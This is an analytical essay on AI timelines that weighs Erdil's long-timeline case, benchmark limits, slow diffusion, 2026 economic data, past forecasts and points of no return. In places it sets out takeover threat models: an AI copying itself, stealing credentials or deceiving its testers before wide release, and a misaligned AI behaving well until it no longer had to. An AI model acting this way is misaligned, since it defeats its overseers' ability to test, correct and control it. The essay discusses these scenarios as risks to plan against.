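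The computer scientist Cal Newport goes further in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, stating flatly that Anthropic and OpenAI can't create superintelligent AI. Claims about what AI can't do have held up poorly this year. On ARC-AGI-3's standard set-up, for example, leading models' scores rose from 0.5% in March to 70.3% in November. Arguments that progress will take longer are harder to answer than claims that it will hit a permanent barrier.

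### Erdil's case for twenty years

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025), Erdil put the full automation of remote work about 20 years away, with a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. He considered this aggressive by most people's standards, but not by those of AI researchers.

People with short timelines often argue that AI has improved so much in five years that little can be left to do. Erdil replies that they haven't said which trend they are extending or where it has to end. When he wrote, no benchmark measured how much remote work AI could automate, and labour's share of the US economy had changed so slowly that extending its trend gave a timeline of a century or more. He therefore extended the trend in revenue at NVIDIA, the main supplier of AI chips, until it reached the wages people earn for remote work.

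Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for about 46% of wages. Together these figures imply that such jobs pay $7.4 trillion a year in the United States. The country produces about a quarter of the world's output, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because most countries have a smaller share of such jobs.

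Buyers spent about $100 billion on NVIDIA's AI chips in 2024, so revenue would have to grow 200-fold, or between seven and eight doublings. How long that takes depends almost entirely on whether growth slows:

| Growth in revenue | Time to reach $20 trillion a year |
|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 7 to 8 years |
| Doubles in the first year, then each doubling takes 1.43 times as long as the last | 26 to 38 years |
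| Rises by a constant $80 billion a year | About 250 years |

Erdil considered a slowdown like the one in the middle row most plausible, though his median of 20 years was somewhat shorter. He pointed to internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. After the dotcom crash, growth was about ten times slower, and the industry's inflation-adjusted revenue has doubled at most twice since 2000.

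However, this revenue threshold may be too high. If AI did all the world's remote work for a tenth of what people charge, its revenue would be only $2 trillion. Even with the slowdown in the middle row, NVIDIA's revenue would reach that in just under nine years.

Erdil doesn't expect AI to be that cheap at first, because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that arithmetic is easy for machines and walking is hard, while the reverse is true for people. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to make brains efficient at seeing and moving, but almost no time to make them efficient at long division. Machines should therefore have their biggest advantage on tasks that brains do badly, and a smaller one on each further task they learn. By Erdil's figures, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster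 at research tasks that require many steps.

Erdil concludes that AI will initially need at least as much computation to do all remote work as the brains of the people who do it now. At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10^21 FLOP per second. Carlsmith's central estimate for a human brain is 10^15 FLOP per second, so those chips matched the computing power of about four million brains. Erdil calculates that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year could buy 10^26 FLOP per second, about ten times the computing power of all human brains.

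This calculation supports a date in the 2030s about as well as one in the 2040s. If the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales now do, it will match the computing power of all human brains in 2033 and reach Erdil's figure in early 2036. Sustaining that growth would take a huge number of new factories and power stations, so his slower assumption might still be right. If the estimate of the brain's computing power is wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, the dates move by five years.

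Some later developments support Erdil. AI work has become expensive at the top end, with a tenth of OpenAI's researchers using more than $7,000 of it a day. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an October report that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below its earlier projections. But Erdil also did not expect algorithmic progress to accelerate much until AI had automated a large part of the economy. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its old rate counts against that, unless extra computation for experiments explains most of the gain.

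Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has shortened his timeline. In an interview alongside Kokotajlo, reported in podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He gave around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, with AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's figure is lower mainly because he doubts that a fixed stock of chips and real-world data can support a long run of accelerating research. Kokotajlo replied that weaknesses such as AI's need for so much data would disappear fairly quickly once AI did all the research.

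Erdil also expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam by the end of 2027. That is close to what Kokotajlo wanted OmegaStar to do, so even a prominent long-timeline forecaster doesn't think that route will fail at its first task. Erdil doubts that success at games will quickly lead to success at everything else.

A shortage of chips for hundreds of millions of AI workers would slow the economic effect of every route, but it would hardly slow research inside an AI company. Colossus 2 alone has the computing power of about 1.5 million brains by Carlsmith's estimate, and the leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers. The timing of the point of no return therefore depends more on whether Erdil is right that a researcher's work is full of messy detail and won't be much easier to automate than remote work in general. If he is, both the economic change and the danger from self-improving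 AI would come later.

### Skills that depend on checkable answers

AI is best at work that a computer can check, but much important work gives no quick or clear result. A doctor may wait years to learn whether a treatment prevented a stroke, and a government may never know whether a tax caused the change that followed it.

Tadepalli explains why this matters for forecasts of an intelligence explosion. In the AI Futures Project's model, further AI research is enough to get from a superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Many people with long timelines think that step depends on data that AI research can't produce. METR's assessment of Anthropic did not cover that step, so it gives them no reason to change their minds.

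Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) uses self-driving cars as an example of how safety limits the speed at which AI can learn from the real world. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software drove in harder conditions and collected better data. But this took more than two decades, because a crash can kill someone and companies could expand each round of testing only a little. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people or organisations.

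In reply, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some of them after only ten or twenty hours at the wheel. The long wait for self-driving cars shows how inefficiently AI learned from data, and better AI might need far less data. This is a good answer where people already learn quickly, but a weaker one where the experiment itself is slow. Suppose perfecting a treatment takes ten two-year trials, each dependent on the result of the last. An AI that chose its trials well enough to need only three would finish in six years instead of 20, but thinking faster would not shorten those six years.

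*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* makes the most direct case that AI research can escape this limit (Patel, 2026). Patel concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything and that a system able to solve Millennium Prize problems can't do his video editor's job. But he thinks AI research, like mathematics, offers many measures that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters a new video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves.

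Patel also argues that a learning method can be useful far beyond the task that led to it. Researchers invented the Transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at writing text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and those models later became useful in many other fields. To help a later AI learn medicine, an automated AI researcher would have to find a method that learns it from as few cases as a medical student sees, but it would not have to learn medicine itself. Patel expects such systems to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

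One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, objects that choosing the measure is most of the work. Someone has to turn a vague aim into a score that AI can't raise by cheating, and then supply data and environments for it to practise on. Patel answers that, in his study with Han, public training data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially, which didn't require expertise in medicine or law. But that study was about text prediction, and to train a model to write good legal contracts, a developer also needs some way to tell which contracts are good.

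The evidence so far favours Patel on whether skills spread at all, but his critics on how evenly they spread. The tests that models design for METR, for instance, have improved only from clearly inadequate to borderline. Even an AI that learns fast would still need access to hospitals, factories and government offices. It therefore seems quite possible that AI will be superb at AI research some years before it is superb at everything, even though it would be getting better throughout.

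Such a gap would slow teams of language models and agents when they moved into work with vague goals. It would also slow Skunkworks, which depends on physical prototypes, and Neuromorph, which depends on measurements of real brains. It would do little to slow hacking, where a break-in either works or fails, but it would probably postpone a coup, which requires political judgement that is hard to practise.

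But this obstacle might bring a point of no return closer in one respect. If AI speeds up only checkable work, progress on capability will outpace progress on alignment, which is harder to check. An AI could then become very hard to control while it was still mediocre at medicine and poor at management.

### High scores and unusable work

Even on tasks that AI can do, a benchmark score may be a poor guide to how useful the AI is to an employer. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool that the hospital software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.

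Mazeika and colleagues (2025) created the *Remote Labor Index* to measure useful work more directly. They gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anyone who had judged AI by its high scores on other tests would have badly overestimated how much of this work it could do.

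Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The odds of success had risen 27-fold, from 1:39 to about 7:10. If they rose by the same factor over the next thirteen months, the score would reach 95% in December 2027. Two points are a weak basis for a trend, and the remaining projects may be the hardest. But sceptics could cite this test in 2025 as evidence of a huge gap, and its results now suggest that the gap is closing fast.

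Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs, because the client has already decided what to ask for and can reject the result. Epoch AI tested something closer to ordinary employment by giving six recent models tasks from its own work and having people grade the results. Hong found that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although their scores on Epoch AI's combined benchmark index are about the same. Two models with similar combined benchmark scores can therefore differ widely in how useful they are.

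The best results came from a well-defined job, analysing a data centre, which two Claude models did at the level of a contractor. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is especially serious in teams of models, where one model has to recognise another's poor work.

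An average score of 82% is more useful than it sounds if a person can fix the rest quickly. If checking and fixing take a third of the time the job used to take, the worker gets three times as much done. But the company still needs the worker, and if the AI's mistakes are hard to find, fixing them may take longer than starting again. Benchmarks that give partial credit therefore tend to overstate how close AI is to replacing people more than how much it can help them.

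Unreliable AI delays entrenchment, because employers and governments won't come to depend on systems that need constant correction. It also delays a seizure of power if the plot requires thousands of automated decisions to go right. It does much less to protect against attackers. Suppose a system succeeds 41.3% of the time and its attempts are independent. An employer who needs ten tasks in a row done correctly will get them about once in 7,000 tries, while a hacker who needs only one success in ten attempts will get it 99.5% of the time.

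### AI as normal technology

A useful invention can take decades to change an economy, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this of AI. They distinguish four stages that move at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or an organisation's decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through the economy. Faster laboratory progress directly speeds up only invention.

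They had earlier examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting who will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most still relied on statistical methods that were decades old. Organisations avoided newer methods partly because nobody could predict how a complicated model would behave in every situation. Regulators reinforce this caution in fields such as medicine.

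Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against judging adoption by the number of people who have tried AI. A study they cite found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The resulting gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points.

The case for long timelines doesn't depend on denying that AI will be transformative. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan compared AI's eventual effect to that of the industrial revolution, and an effect of that size meets the definition of transformative AI. He disagrees with people such as Kokotajlo about how fast it will happen and whether people will remain in control. He said the framework applies "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, and gave recursive self-improvement as a possible example. He takes that possibility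 seriously, but doubts that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

The AI Futures Project replies that how fast AI is adopted will depend on the boldest users rather than the most careful. Hospitals may take years to approve a tool for predicting sepsis, but in one survey 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their institutions. In another, use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. People can use a language model without special training because they can talk to it much as they would to an assistant.

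Which organisations adopt AI may matter more than how many do. The AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and the military. AI companies know how to use their own models and face little regulation in doing so. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. In the summer of 2025, the US Defense Department signed $800 million of contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. If these organisations move quickly, slow adoption by hospitals and builders won't prevent a loss of control or a coup.

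Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, makes the point about laboratories most starkly. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that he thinks people might have very little chance of controlling a system even if its developers had trained it entirely inside a data centre. If development continues without a slowdown, he sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Few other experts would give such a high figure, but his reasoning about where the danger starts doesn't depend on it. A system could copy itself, steal credentials or deceive the staff who test it before it is in widespread use.

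Slow diffusion would delay the economic effects of every route, along with entrenchment, but it would barely delay a danger that begins inside an AI company. It might even make that danger harder to prevent, because voters and officials who saw little change in their own lives would have less reason to demand action.

The two camps agree on more than their forecasts suggest. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor, Kokotajlo and others accept that AI could still be failing at routine tasks in 2029 even if its economic effect rivalled the internet's. They also agree that nobody has solved alignment, and that governments should require transparency and independent audits and prevent AI companies from pursuing recursive self-improvement without monitoring.

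### Productivity, jobs and software releases

Economic data from 2026 mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor on timing. In the third quarter, US nonfarm businesses produced 2.1% more per hour worked than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (2026). That was at the low end of the range for the past two years. Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires the economy to double every two and a half years, or grow by about 32% a year.

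The whole economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in that quarter. Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the government's upward revision partly to investment in AI. Building data centres adds to output whether or not the AI they run proves useful, so this growth is better evidence of confidence in AI than of its results.

Employment data are mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total employment in those occupations has not noticeably fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had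 substantially cut hiring, and Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) adds that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure.

Call centres ought to be among the first workplaces to show large job losses, since chatbots can already do much of the work. Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. That is a real reversal after ten years of growth, but far from mass replacement.

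Software is a better test of what happens when AI makes one part of a job much faster. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He et al. (2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The developers doubled the number of code changes they proposed, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. Among software developers more broadly, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that downloads did not rise to match.

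The two percentages fit together if writing code used to take about 36% of the effort behind a release:

releases compared with before = 1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8) ≈ 1.3

By the same formula, even instant and free code would raise releases by only 56%, because designing the software, reviewing it and finding out what users want would still take time. A study that Ars Technica covered in October, summarised by AI Forecast Ledger, likewise found that human code review absorbed the gains. Companies can remove this limit if they trust AI to review the code, but models that prefer their own work to better work by people are poorly suited to reviewing.

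All this fits a slow economic transformation, but it doesn't rule out a fast one later. Kulveit and colleagues showed with a simple model of wages that workers may do well until shortly before machines can do the whole job. A firm keeps a worker as long as it needs one for the last tenth of the work, and then may suddenly not need one at all. Flat productivity is therefore better evidence about AI's present abilities than about the next five years.

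Workers' share of national income bears on entrenchment. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Many things besides AI affect this share, and a decline of a few points doesn't mean that governments have stopped depending on workers. But the share is moving in the direction that Kulveit and colleagues suggested watching for.

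### The record of past forecasts

In 1965, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was wrong, and so were many others who expected human-level AI soon. Williams treats caution about such predictions as ordinary good reasoning, because extraordinary events are rare and predicting one requires strong evidence.

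A simple calculation shows how much a long run of failure should count. Treat each of the 70 years since AI research began in 1956 as a failed attempt at human-level AI. A standard rule for events that have never happened then gives the chance of success in the next ten years:

10 ÷ (70 + 1 + 10) ≈ 12%

The argument's weak point is that it treats all years alike. Simon made his prediction when computers were trillions of times slower than today's, and developers have gained at least six orders of magnitude in effective compute since 2020. If each tenfold increase in compute counts as an attempt, the last few years contain a large share of all the attempts so far, and the next few will contain many more. The same run of failures is then much weaker evidence about the coming decade.

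Forecasts based on computation have a better record than Simon's. In 1999, Ray Kurzweil combined an estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^16 operations per second, with the falling price of computation, and predicted human-level AI in 2029. He may still be wrong, but his date looks much less strange now than in 1999. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* contrasts this method with extrapolating from the limits of current systems. The Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013), for example, assumed that computers could take over a job only if programmers could plan for every contingency, an assumption that generative AI soon made obsolete.

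Recent forecasters have often underestimated AI. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the length of software task that the best model would complete half the time by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave only a 20% chance to more than about 40. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative, because a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, up from five. The confidence interval for the new model was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but METR's November figure of about a working week is near the top of her range.

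The most optimistic forecasts have erred the other way. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By July the figure looked closer to 75%. At that pace, a development the scenario placed two years away would take two years and eight months. Yet Lifland and colleagues now calculate from METR's estimates that AI's contribution to research speed is five months ahead of the scenario.

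The record therefore doesn't justify dismissing forecasts out of habit or accepting the earliest date uncritically. It gives no reason to expect any particular route to take longer, and it applies equally to forecasts of economic change and of a point of no return. But it is worse to prepare ten years too late, when it may be impossible to do anything more, than to waste some effort by preparing ten years too early.

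### An obstacle that several routes could share

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They had invited 182 and deliberately sought people with different views, so the numbers can't be generalized to the whole field. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks.

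Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said that they had watched several confident objections turn out to be false, and that academic culture rewards criticism and punishes talk of intelligence explosions. Sceptics answered that companies need to impress investors and attract people who already believe in rapid progress. Both explanations for the disagreement are plausible, but neither shows who is right about the technology.

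Their views on what is missing are more useful. Eleven participants mentioned computation as a limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from deciding what research is worth doing, and often expected the second ability, sometimes called research taste, to be harder to automate. A doctoral student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that a model trained on typical examples will tend to produce typical ideas. Two participants thought generating ideas would be easy and judging them difficult.

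Two milestones that one company researcher proposed can now be compared with results. The first was AI completing 40-hour tasks, which he guessed in 2025 might take another five doublings in task length. METR's latest estimate is about 40 hours. The second was models being able to rank their own answers. He thought self-improvement would need this, and that human time would then stop being a constraint. Hong found that models favour their own output over better human work, which suggests that they have not fully reached this milestone.

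Poor judgement could hold back several routes at once. A contest between teams of language models would keep the wrong teams, agents would learn to please a grader instead of a user, and an AI researcher would use a data centre to run experiments that weren't worth running. Skunkworks would also be held back if general models had to choose its designs. Simulated evolution might be less affected, because selection would depend on survival in the virtual world, but it is years behind in computation.

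The possibility of a shared obstacle should lower confidence that having many routes makes success likely. Suppose three routes each have a 70% chance of success. If those chances were independent, the chance that at least one route succeeds would be 97%. If the only significant risk were a shared obstacle with a 25% chance of blocking every route, that figure would be about 75%, and adding similar routes would not raise it.

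AI's continued lack of judgement would delay both the economic change and the point of no return, whereas slow adoption would delay only the economic change. Companies would still need people to choose goals, notice mistakes and decide when to stop, and those people could refuse. This protection would be incomplete, because a small group planning a coup could supply its own judgement and use AI for the rest, and a hacking system needs little judgement to break into a poorly defended network.

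Outsiders might also learn very late that the obstacle had gone. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only four expected a public release. The most common reason given for keeping a model internal was that selling it would help competitors. Ten participants also mentioned limited computation, since chips serving customers can't run experiments. One of them suggested that $100,000 of computation might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. A company with such a model would therefore have good commercial reasons to keep it private, and sceptics outside the company would still be testing an older one.

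## Turning the assessments into dates and probabilities

Five routes that each have an even chance of working seem to make success almost certain. If their chances are independent, all five fail only once in 32 times, so the chance that at least one works is 97%. But suppose there is a 30% chance of a shared obstacle that defeats all five. For each route to keep a 50% chance overall, it must have a 71% chance when the obstacle is absent. Then:

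chance that at least one works = 0.7 × (1 − 0.29^5) ≈ 70%

Each route looks as promising as before, yet the chance that all of them fail has risen from 3% to 30%.

### Kokotajlo's 90% and 99%

*Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* gives a 90% chance that 10^35 FLOP would be enough. Kokotajlo's figure before he allowed for doubt was 99%, which he called overconfident. The chance that at least one programme works can't exceed one minus the chance of an obstacle that defeats them all, so defending 99% means giving all such obstacles together less than 1%. Kokotajlo reached 99% because the only such obstacle he could describe was a special mental structure so hard to find that even Crystal Nights would miss it. AI's poor judgement is now a more ordinary candidate.

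A safer way to combine the routes is to take them in order and estimate how likely each is to work if the earlier ones have failed. If simulated evolution has a 20% chance of working after language models and trained agents fail, and simulated brains have a 10% chance after evolution fails too, someone who starts at 85% for language models and trained agents reaches 89% overall, almost exactly Kokotajlo's figure. Someone who starts at 40% reaches 57%. The total depends mostly on the starting estimate, so the five programmes amount to little more than one main route with some fallbacks.

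These probabilities should also change as developers move through the compute range. Suppose effective compute has reached 10^30 FLOP in 2020 terms without producing transformative AI. Suppose also that each forecaster spread their probability evenly over the orders of magnitude from 10^23 to 10^35, and gave each order of magnitude beyond that the same probability. The last column assumes that effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year.

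| Original chance that 10^35 FLOP is enough | Chance after 10^30 FLOP has fallen short | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | Mid-2029 |
| 90% | 79% | Early 2030 |
| 50% | 29% | Mid-2035 |

The middle column is too pessimistic because it accounts only for the fact that no transformation has happened yet. The models trained along the way also learned to prove major theorems and complete a week's worth of programming, which someone who gave 50% in 2020 would probably not have expected so soon. Companies may also find transformative uses for models they already have. On balance, about 80% for the rest of the range is easier to defend than 99% or 29%.

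The disagreement also matters less for dates than it used to. In 2021, moving from 50% to 80% brought the median forward by about ten years. Now, moving from 50% to 90% brings it forward by only about five years, because effective compute is growing much faster than Cotra assumed.

### From a capability date to a point of no return

How many years before the usual milestones Kokotajlo's point of no return would come depends on what people could still do and how long it would take:

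point of no return = date of the dangerous capability − time needed by the quickest remedy that would work

The relevant capability is the one that would end people's control. This might be a superhuman AI researcher inside one company, which could exist well before any change in the economy.

Estimates of the time needed vary widely. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that solving the alignment problem would probably take more than a year, and that a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only people did the research. With huge numbers of fast, trustworthy AI researchers, he thought it might take a few years. One reason it could take so long is that a misaligned AI might behave well until it no longer had to, so developers can't rely on quick tests to reveal their mistakes. They might also have to stop and restart training several times. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, is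 more hopeful. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Here is an illustrative example. Suppose a national law limiting the pace of AI development takes one year to pass and enforce, a verified agreement between the United States and China takes two, and a reliable alignment method takes four. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. If that is the dangerous capability, people have to start each remedy by the end of the year shown:

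| Remedy | Time needed | Automation in 2027 | Automation in 2035 | Automation in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National law | 1 year | 2026 | 2034 | 2044 |
| US–China agreement | 2 years | 2025 | 2033 | 2043 |
| Alignment method | 4 years | 2023 | 2031 | 2041 |

On the shortest timeline, the point of no return is the end of 2026. Only the law could still be in place in time, and legislators would have to start this month. On the longer timelines, the point of no return is the end of 2034 or 2044, but relying on alignment research alone stops being an option three years earlier.

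One remedy can also give another time to work. If the law delayed automation by two years, to the end of 2029, negotiators would have until the end of 2027 to start work on an agreement. Alignment research that began now would finish at the end of 2030, so the agreement would need to add only one more year. A modest first delay can therefore be worth much more than the time it adds directly. Work already done also shortens the time a remedy still needs.

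The subtraction assumes that a remedy will still work when it is ready, but it might not. Paul Christiano argues in his interview with Patel that AI companies' security is too weak to stop China from stealing a superintelligent system or the methods for building it. After such a theft, the companies could no longer slow down safely, even if they saw their models going wrong. In the example, a theft could make the national law useless long before its deadline.

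Forethought expects outreach to students, support for junior politicians and a stronger AI safety field in China to be useful mainly if automation comes in 2035 or later. Detailed plans that use existing techniques are most valuable if it comes in 2027. People who can work on the problem immediately may therefore do the most good by preparing for short timelines, while funders may do more by preparing for 2035, because they would have time to spend large sums well.

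Nobody knows which column is right, so a planner needs a probability:

chance that it is already too late to start = chance that the capability arrives before the remedy is ready

Ord applies this to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI roughly a one-in-five chance of arriving by then, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. In August, Kokotajlo forecast a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030. By that forecast, a project that has to be ready before the automated coder arrives, but finishes in April 2030, has a 90% chance of being too late.

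### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

Lifland and colleagues based their August forecasts on the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, AI companies' revenue, and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Their simplest method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that uplift would be about 20 when an automated coder arrived. On these estimates, uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

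The date is sensitive to both the starting uplift and the doubling time. An earlier METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029. If the quantity doubles every three and a half months instead of every five, Kokotajlo's starting point gives November 2027.

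The three methods gave similar dates, but the authors' overall forecasts differed by more than two years because they weighed the evidence differently. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. All three medians assume developers go as fast as is technically feasible.

After METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared, Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an acceleration by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the boldest. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there is a slowdown.

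The date implied by the new evidence depends on the method used. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives July or September 2027, even with no further speedup from automation. Extending the labour uplift reported by staff gives mid-2028. When restricted to runs that match the November acceleration, the full model has a median of February 2027, but it gives later dates if the runs must also match a smaller acceleration in May.

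The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them depend on data from Anthropic. An error in those data would skew several of their results at once. The model's failure in August is also a reason for caution. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion, so their revised model may still contain the same mistake, which could make the new dates too early or too late.

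### Other forecasters' changes of view

Earlier this year, Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away, but now expects it by 2030. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites the speed of progress in mathematics, where AI went from struggling with four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours this autumn. Ord objects that AI has shown little ability to ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less for AI research, because mathematicians want to understand ideas, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that make training cheaper or models better. Persistent work on well-defined problems is therefore more valuable to AI companies.

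Patel also cites an Anthropic report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. That is very fast growth, but the last 25% of the work may be much harder to automate than the first 25%.

Christiano, speaking in a personal capacity, thinks the risk of an AI takeover within the next year is closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if companies proceed as fast as they can. The two figures don't conflict, because the 10% covers a single year and allows for some slowing, while the 50% covers the whole transition at full speed.

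Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should shorten but thinks some people are now overreacting. He gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and considers a full point of no return that year possible but unlikely. He would accept only plans that work whether the crucial events come then or later.

Others have barely moved towards such dates. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Ord's forecast from earlier this year, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He argues that when well-informed people disagree so much, nobody should be confident that their own side is right. Many of the forecasters also have wide distributions, which overlap far more than you would expect from their medians.

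| Forecaster (2026) | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August | Automated coder | November 2027 (80% interval: January 2027 to April 2030) | As fast as technically feasible |
| Halstead, August | Automated coder | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) | As fast as technically feasible |
| Lifland, August | Automated coder | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) | As fast as technically feasible |
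| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano, November | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year | No slowdown |
| Mowshowitz, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | No collective slowdown |
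| Patel, November | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | None stated |
| Ord, early 2026 | AI that could take over if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 (3 to 100 years away) | None stated |

Ord's advice to keep a wide distribution still seems right after November, though his forecast predates METR's report and should probably move earlier. A wide distribution can put substantial probability on both 2027 and the 2040s.

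### How AI 2027 has held up

Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. They had predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by the middle of the year, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted. AI's speed-up of software research was behind their forecast, mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

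By August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that events overall were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI progresses from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 80% of that pace, counting from publication in April 2025, the same events would run from mid-2027 to autumn 2028.

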